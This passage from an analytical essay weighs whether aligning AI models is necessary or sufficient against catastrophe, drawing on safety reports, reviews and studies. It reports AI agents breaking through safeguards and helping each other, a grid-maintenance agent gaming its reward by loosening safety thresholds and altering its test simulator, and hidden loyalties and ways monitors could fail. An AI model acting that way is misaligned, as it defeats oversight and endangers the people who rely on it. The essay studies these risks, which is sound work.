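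These accounts are compatible. Training and impossible tasks explain why the agents tried, missing safeguards explain why they succeeded, and management decisions explain why nobody stopped them sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also gives more than one kind of cause for the company's own incidents. In three of them, Claude models got into real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

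The security and management readings do count against premise 4 as a claim about today's agents. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the July attack, then those agents could not defeat good, working safeguards. But an agent faces safeguards as an organisation actually runs them, and these may be much weaker than the design if staff have switched some off for a test or explained away alarms. Research on disasters such as Challenger, which Kroll and colleagues use against the idea of a safe component, gives little reason to expect organisations to run their safeguards perfectly for years. Defenders of the weights argument can also use this research, because what the agent tries to do matters more when the organisation is less reliable.

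### Low risk because of limited ability

If external safeguards were what kept current models safe, that would be decent evidence against premise 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to show why a developer's own models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It combines claims about ability, alignment and safeguards:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
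- Severe misalignment that is present in all contexts, and that Anthropic has not discovered, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some contexts.
- They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from undiscovered misalignment that is present in all contexts.

So Anthropic expects least from its safeguards in roughly the case that premise 4 describes, an agent with a persistent hidden aim.

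Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

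METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions. That power would normally make a review more favourable, so the criticisms deserve some weight.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, relied on the same reasoning. It found that agents could start small unauthorised operations but were too inept to do much damage with them. This finding is reassuring only while agents remain inept, and developers are working hard to make them more competent because customers want agents that can manage a long project without blunders.

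They may not notice when it ends, either. As discussed under premise 1, tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

### Defenders with AI

A common reply is that defenders will have AI too, so if attackers and defenders both become ten times as capable, the balance between them need not change. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, wrote that the July attack put this idea to a real test and that it fell short.

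That verdict is too harsh, because the defending AI was mostly absent. OpenAI believes its monitors would have caught the agents, but those monitors were not running on the evaluations. The events of July show that a company can have good AI defences and fail to use them, which is a different problem from an agent defeating defences that are in use.

Defenders inside an AI company also have advantages that an ordinary victim of hacking lacks. They own the computers on which the agent runs and can often read its reasoning. They can test copies of it in thousands of staged situations. They can also use their own models to attack their defences and find gaps before the agent does, as OpenAI is now doing. The agent cannot practise against the real safeguards in the same way without risking an alarm.

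Faster agents may erode those advantages. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting serious misbehaviour, and gives them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. That hour would have been more than enough in July, when the first detectable sign came more than a day before the break-in. Agents that moved 24 times as fast would have broken in about an hour after that sign, while staff were still deciding what to do. OpenAI is working towards shutdowns that need no human decision in the most severe cases. These would stop some legitimate work by mistake, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to make them less sensitive.

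The reply also assumes that the defending AI will stay on the defenders' side. The July agents readily helped other agents, even when doing so set back their own tasks. A developer can reduce the danger by using an older, weaker model as the monitor, since it is less able to conspire, but a weak monitor is more likely to miss what a strong agent is doing. A developer that uses a strong monitor has to align it. AI defences may therefore make aligning every agent less urgent, but they add another model that has to be trustworthy.

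The balance between attackers and defenders is harder to judge for society at large. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage in computer security to attackers, and they consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action. The balance may differ for biological attacks, where a defender with excellent software still has to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

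### Intelligence and power

Another objection is that intelligence alone does not give an agent the power to act, just as it does not free a prisoner. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would need computers, money, access and probably people who cooperate, and it would have to keep them while others tried to take them away. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise safety researchers for treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself. They prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

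The objection is right about what intelligence requires, but developers supply much of it themselves. They give agents tools, credentials and permission to write code because agents are of little use without them. The July agents also used much that OpenAI had never given them, including login details that people had left exposed on the internet and computing power that a customer of another company had rented.

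The agents never became independent of OpenAI, however. Every agent ran on OpenAI's computers and at its expense, so the company could end the attack by stopping the runs. It also rebuilt the systems they had taken over. To satisfy step 4, an agent would have to cause damage that outlasts its shutdown. It might put a working copy of its weights beyond reach, help to release a pathogen, or secretly alter the systems that train and monitor later models. No published account of the July attack describes anything of that kind.

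The whole argument can be put into one product. Let n be the number of tasks that agents carry out, m the share in which an agent tries to get past its safeguards, e the share of those attempts that succeed, and l the share of successes that nobody can undo. The expected number of lasting failures is

n × m × e × l.

Suppose that agents carry out a billion tasks and try to get past their safeguards in one out of 10,000. If 0.1% of attempts succeed and 1% of successes are lasting, the expected number of lasting successes is 1. A developer could reduce this to 0.1 either by training agents to make a tenth as many attempts or by improving the safeguards so that attempts are a tenth as likely to succeed.

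Under Premise 4, e and l rise towards 1 as agents become more capable. If both reach 1 and the rate of attempts stays the same, the expected number is 100,000. The safeguards would then no longer reduce the total, and developers would have to make attempts 100,000 times rarer to bring it back to 1.

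## Whether aligning the model is necessary, and why it is not enough

The four premises, as qualified, describe how a model could do great harm where its developer's safeguards are missing or have failed. The conclusion of the weights argument is that developers must align the model. Whether that follows depends on which harms they want to prevent and what else they could do about them.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

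Alignment may be indispensable against one kind of catastrophe and useless against another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it threatens harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Let K be the set of such events in which AI plays an essential part, and let ε be the highest probability of K that people will accept over some period. Then:

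- Alignment is necessary if every workable policy that keeps the probability of K at or below ε includes it.
- Alignment is sufficient if every policy that includes it keeps the probability of K at or below ε.

For example, suppose that over ten years there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe from people misusing released or stolen weights, and a 1% chance of one from agents acting on their own initiative. Suppose also that alignment prevents 5% of the misuse catastrophes and 90% of the agent catastrophes, while keeping the weights private and secure prevents 90% of the misuse catastrophes and none of the agent catastrophes.

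| Measures taken | Misuse of released or stolen weights | Agents acting on their own | Total (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment only | 0.95% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Private, secure weights only | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Both | 0.095% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

If people will accept a 0.5% risk, both measures are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If they will accept a 1.1% risk, either measure is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Two people who agree on every number in the table can therefore disagree about whether alignment is necessary if one tolerates more risk than the other.

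Treating every catastrophe as proof that the model was misaligned would also make alignment sufficient, but only by definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against this. He imagines an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, the system did what its makers wanted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on results would relabel it as misaligned. Großmann argues that the target must be fixed beforehand, just as a court judges negligence by what someone could have known at the time. "Acting as the developer intended" meets that requirement, although he adds that intentions conflict, change over time and may change because of AI itself.

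### What protects on each route

The premises describe four routes to a catastrophe, and alignment helps much more on some than on others.

| Route | Model-level alignment | Leaving out the dangerous ability | Withholding or guarding the weights | Society's defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Weak, because the holder can retrain the model | Better, because abilities are costlier to restore | Closes the route | Still apply |
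| Theft | Weak, for the same reason | Better, for the same reason | Closes the route to thieves the security can stop | Still apply |
| The model copies its own weights | Strong, because it removes the motive | Helps, if the model lacks the skills to leave | Helps, but the model may already be inside | Can slow the copies' spread |
| An agent defeats safeguards in place | Strong, because it makes attempts rarer | Helps, but makes the agent less useful | No effect | Can limit the damage |

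The main difficulty for the weights argument is that anyone who has a model's weights can easily retrain its alignment away. The argument's defenders often cite release and theft to show why alignment matters, since it is the only safeguard from the developer that remains once the model is on someone else's computer. Release and theft are better reasons to keep the weights private, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of them, which is much harder to undo by tampering.

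Some people who hold a model's weights will want it misaligned. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recalls ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous developer built in 2023 and instructed to destroy humanity. It posted some threats on social media and did no harm. A person with the same purpose and the weights of a much more capable model would retrain it to remove its alignment. The essay also notes that its most concrete catastrophe, an engineered pathogen, requires only an AI that makes the work easier for a person, not one that acts by itself.

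Alignment still has some value after a release, because most people who download a model don't want a dangerous one. A hospital that runs an open-weight agent has no reason to remove its good behaviour, and may lack the skill to notice or repair bad behaviour. If the developer leaves a misaligned tendency in the weights, every honest user's copy will have it, and the developer cannot replace those copies. So alignment protects against accidents in released models but does little to stop determined criminals.

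The other two routes don't require anyone to want the harm. If a model copies itself or attacks the systems around it because of its own aims, changing those aims removes the cause. The step from the premises to the conclusion is most persuasive here, provided that no other measure with acceptable drawbacks would prevent the same catastrophes.

### Not building the model

The surest alternative to aligning AI models is to stop developing them, because there would then be no new models to align. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, called for a halt to all AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

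A worldwide stop would be very hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* uses nuclear weapons to show how much such measures can require. Limiting the spread of these weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military conflict. The essay also objects that extraordinary interventions often rely on emergency powers, which bypass the processes that normally hold governments to account.

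Defenders of the weights argument can reply that a stop postpones the need for alignment, and the institute's own statement makes alignment the condition for starting again. A stop would also come too late for some abilities, since anyone can already download a model that builds complete cyberattacks. But it could prevent more dangerous models, and a long enough delay might be very valuable. Großmann argues that people can't solve alignment once and for all, because it gets harder as AI operates in more settings. If he is right, a stop that lasts until alignment is solved would continue indefinitely.

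### Limiting what the model can do

A developer could instead build models that are useful but too weak to cause a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most precise argument for this. It proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer specifies an enormous amount about what people want.

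Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designer rewards it for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulator tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Its reward rises while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A clumsy agent could not do this, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

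The designer could forbid this particular trick, but a capable agent would have others to choose from. The theorem gives a lower bound on the information needed to rule out enough of them:

I ≥ D(v, u) / p, where D(v, u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

I is the number of bits of information the agent's objective contains about the designer's real preferences. The value v is the lowest average result that counts as safe, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. The value u is roughly the average result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for how much the results vary. The probability p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried.

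The proof needs these conditions:

- The objective scores only outcomes, and ignores the actions that lead to them.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and chooses whatever strategy scores highest.
- Knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. (A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of outcomes but none between them.)
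- How good outcomes are has no bearing on which ones the agent can bring about.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. Someone who learns that people dislike dying in fires can infer that they would also dislike drowning. The version with clusters partly answers this objection, but real preferences also follow patterns that connect very different outcomes.

The bound also depends heavily on u. If v is 0.5, u is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A developer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure because they think that describing even one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of them in case most proved unattainable. Their figure requires u to be extremely small. The theorem makes an old worry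 precise, but whether it applies to real systems depends on quantities nobody has measured.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer supplies, some objective, optimised to a limited degree, makes the agent do better than the best policy that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. This assumes that some uninformed policies are better than others. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning, or by ending training early.

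So the theorem supports limiting capability more directly than it supports alignment. If its conditions hold, writing a better objective in advance is hopeless. Marklund and colleagues suggest instead that the agent keep learning what people want as it works.

Someone who thinks the weights carry the risk can reply in two ways. First, a proof that a safe level of capability exists doesn't tell a developer where that level is. Tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and a new harness can raise its abilities after release. Second, customers pay for competence, so a company that stays at the safe level loses them to one that doesn't. Both replies are fair, but they show that limiting capability is hard to sustain, which is also true of alignment.

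The theorem doesn't settle what today's models will do either. Developers usually train a model and then deploy it with fixed weights, and such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe. This gap matters because the experiments on misaligned goals suggest that current models follow conditional rules more than a single fixed objective.

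### Restraining an imperfect model

Developers could also accept that models will sometimes have bad aims and concentrate on stopping them from acting on those aims, which researchers call control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They want research into better methods, tools that make known methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

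This claim is about where to spend additional money, whereas the weights argument is about whether developers can do without alignment altogether, so both can be right. If a company has spent heavily on alignment and neglected control, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, then more spending on control may bring larger gains even though the earlier spending on alignment was essential. Halving the number of attempts reduces expected harm as much as halving the share that get past safeguards, so the better purchase is whichever costs less at the time.

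The disagreement is about how those costs will change. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with more capable agents. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the pair's earlier work, accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people time to find something better. It also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. But it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to outgrow such measures.

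They compare the problem to espionage. A company facing ordinary criminals can rely on passwords and spam filters, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy, however good its computer security is. On this analogy, a very capable AI is an insider, so its loyalty matters.

The analogy is useful, but it implies that an AI developer in a similar position would need both alignment and control. Intelligence agencies vet their staff because security alone is insufficient, and they restrict and monitor the same staff because vetting is unreliable. The analogy also assumes an opponent far stronger than the defences, which Kapoor and Narayanan doubt.

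Großmann collects several mathematical results on checking and monitoring models, including one about models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the halting-problem proof, these results rule out a general guarantee from either approach but leave open how well each works on a particular model.

### A society that can absorb the harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defence against misaligned AI, as against misuse, lies outside the model. Stronger computer security and better-protected infrastructure would help against both. They also argue that a dangerous system would fail before anyone trusted it with much. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and redesign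 it long before it ran anything important.

That filter would catch a model whose faults appear everywhere. It is less likely to catch faults that appear only under certain conditions, since some models in the experiments described earlier gave almost no misaligned answers until the prompt contained a particular cue. Gradually promoting a model to more important work also changes its context, so a good record on minor tasks is weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

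Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, goes further in *six thoughts on ai safety*, arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state whose opponents have far larger arsenals. Barak likewise expects society to remain stable as long as defensive AI systems have enough of an advantage over hostile ones.

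He measures both sides roughly by their computing power. If D is the amount used for defence, A the amount used for attack and k the ratio at which defence just holds, society is safe while

D ≥ kA.

Barak does not assume that k is 1, since intelligence may help attackers more than defenders. But he doubts k is enormous. He thinks very large attacks are disproportionately hard, and that many historical attacks, including Pearl Harbor, would not have happened if the attackers had better foreseen the consequences. He also points to the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can impose severe restrictions quickly when they have to.

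If he is right, the world does not need every model to be aligned. This is a serious objection to a strict version of the weights argument, in which one misaligned superintelligence means disaster. But his condition is that aligned systems dominate unaligned ones, so most of the powerful models would still have to be aligned.

Keeping enough computing power on the defenders' side is harder than it sounds, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws. One traitor doesn't turn a whole army, since people have separate minds, but a flaw in a model's weights can turn all its copies at once. Suppose that k is 5, so defenders need five times the attackers' computing power, and that they have 80 units against 10. They need only 50, so they are safe. Now suppose that one developer's model, which runs on 30 of the 80 units, has a hidden aim that leads it to join the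 attackers. The defenders then have 50 units against 40, and would need 200. Using models from several independent developers would reduce this danger, as long as the developers had not made the same mistake in training.

Stopping development is the only alternative that removes the need for alignment entirely, and it does so only while the stop lasts. Limiting what models are capable of and controlling what they do can replace much of it for models near today's level. Relying on stronger defenders assumes aligned models from the start. So alignment is probably necessary to prevent catastrophes that very capable agents cause on their own initiative, if people build such agents and use them widely. The case that alignment is necessary is much weaker for misuse of released or stolen weights.

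### Harmless help that adds up

Even a model that always does what its developer intended can contribute to a catastrophe, because the people using it may have other intentions. In the simplest case, the missing-context problem, an attacker gives the model only the innocent-looking parts of a job.

The missing information may not exist yet. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. Nothing about the task is dangerous at the time, but if a new pathogen later relies on a closely related interaction, the same work could help someone make the pathogen more harmful. Better alignment could not have given the model information about a pathogen that nobody had discovered.

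Barak argues that detection matters more than refusal against such users. Suppose that a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and an attacker needs only one answer. After 300 independent attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of getting it. But if each request also has a 1% chance of alerting an investigator, an attacker who needs 300 requests has only about a 5% chance of going unnoticed. The developer can detect these requests only if it hosts the model, which again supports keeping the weights private.

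### A model loyal to the wrong people

Alignment can also make one kind of catastrophe easier to cause. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, the plotters would no longer need their consent.

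Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments. Leaders of a company or a government might openly deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might build secret loyalties into a model that many institutions then adopt. Or a few people might get exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

A model that helps the head of its company take over a state is acting as its developer intended, if the head of the company decides what the developer intends. It therefore counts as aligned under the definition used here, and the more reliably it obeys, the more useful it is to the plotters. A model with a secret loyalty is harder to classify, because it serves the person who planted the loyalty and betrays everyone else, including most of the developer's staff.

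Developers could respond by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, but they would have to choose what alignment should mean. Barak prefers models that comply with detailed rules and turn to broader moral principles only where the rules have gaps. He accepts that this excludes an AI equivalent of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. A model willing to defy orders could refuse to take part in a coup, but it could also defy legitimate orders for bad reasons. Either way, people outside the company need a way to check whose orders the model follows, and training cannot provide one.

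### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI seizes power and nobody plans a coup. Its argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Workers' pay has been about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. States need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence even when they aren't voting or protesting.

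Suppose that AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every job:

1. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that delegate more to AI.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers' power to shape production shrinks with them.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies more than on taxes from citizens, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
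4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

In a mild version, people stay rich but lose the ability to direct the economy. In a severe one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of influence could even lead to extinction. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss, since it could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted.

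Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out that people notice when they are losing power and organise. He expects conflict over AI, perhaps severe, well before people lose control, and thinks the anticipation of powerful AI could itself disrupt society. Drawing on the history of warfare, he argues that people decide whether to use what a technology makes possible.

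This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they may underestimate it. But the objection doesn't make alignment sufficient, because in Jedlička's account political action stops the slide.

A better reply on behalf of alignment is that AI systems that really served their users' interests would warn users about what was happening and help them coordinate. That might help considerably. But a business owner could understand the warning and still hand over more decisions to AI because competitors were doing the same. The owner would need a law or an agreement that bound the competitors too.

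### Teams of aligned agents

Groups of AI agents can behave worse than any of their members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the AI acted as a consultancy on problems based on real cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. In one of these, it had to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that had led a real lender into discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

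On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. A separate model graded the consultancy proposals against principles from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, single copies of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than teams of the same model. Some of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and got top marks for it. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

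Shen and colleagues traced the problem partly to the division of labour. An agent with a narrow task, such as analysing costs, tends to overlook ethical limits on the whole project. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The agent's developer would have wanted it to refuse, but the refusal had little effect on the result.

A similar result appears in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which covers nine language models. Populations of individually aligned agents could settle into stable misaligned states because the agents tended to follow the majority. A simple model with two competing influences shows how this can happen. Suppose that each agent chooses the acceptable option with probability

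q = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(b + Jm))).

Here b is the agent's own preference for the acceptable option, J is the strength of its tendency to conform, and m is the share of other agents choosing the acceptable option minus the share choosing the unacceptable one. With b = 1 and J = 3, an agent with no information about the others (m = 0) chooses the acceptable option 88% of the time. If nearly all agents in a population start out choosing the acceptable option, almost all of them continue to do so. But if they all start out choosing the unacceptable option, the population settles with only about 2% choosing the acceptable one. The agents are identical in both cases, so testing one agent alone could not predict which state a group would end up in.

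The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. One case study of collusion covers pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Each algorithm may serve its station's owner well while drivers pay more.

None of these studies shows a catastrophe, and a bad business proposal is much less serious than one. Shen and colleagues also used models that developers have since replaced, and they claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings. The problem may also be fixable. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which tested only Claude models, appointing one agent as safety lead and giving the whole team a shared document of safety rules restored the level of alignment that single agents had shown. Both remedies change how the team is organised without changing the weights, so the useful intervention for this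 failure was in the harness.

### Accidents without a faulty part

Such failures fit Kroll and colleagues' argument that a system can fail even when every part works. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a method for finding these failures in advance. It treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system. An accident happens when the system moves outside its safe limits and nothing brings it back.

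*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies her method to systems that contain AI. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each process, through which actions and with what information. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions and the circumstances in which a controller might take them. The controller may have poor instructions, an outdated picture of the process or a faulty sensor, or its actions may take too long to have an effect.

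Suppose one AI agent schedules repairs on an electricity grid and another routes power around lines that are out of service. The first takes a line out of service because demand is low. Before it reports the change, the second sends extra power down a neighbouring line, which overloads. Both agents made sensible decisions given the information they had, and both had the goal of maintaining the power supply. The remedy is faster reporting, or a rule that one agent must confirm a change before the other acts.

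Chin connects this approach to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine into disasters that nobody foresaw. But Chin doesn't treat every AI catastrophe this way. When an attacker uses a capable model to make a biological weapon, the path from cause to harm is fairly direct, and conventional risk management suits that case. The systems view is therefore strongest where many agents and institutions interact, and adds less where a single ability of one model gives an attacker what they lack.

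It also leaves a place for alignment. An AI agent that controls part of a system can cause an accident if it has the wrong aim, just as it can if it has bad information. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework doesn't try to solve alignment, and that nobody knows whether the framework would work for AI more capable than people. An engineer who finds a flaw in an ordinary control system can redesign it without resistance, but can't rely on redesign if an AI agent's own aims lead it to conceal the flaw or work around the change.
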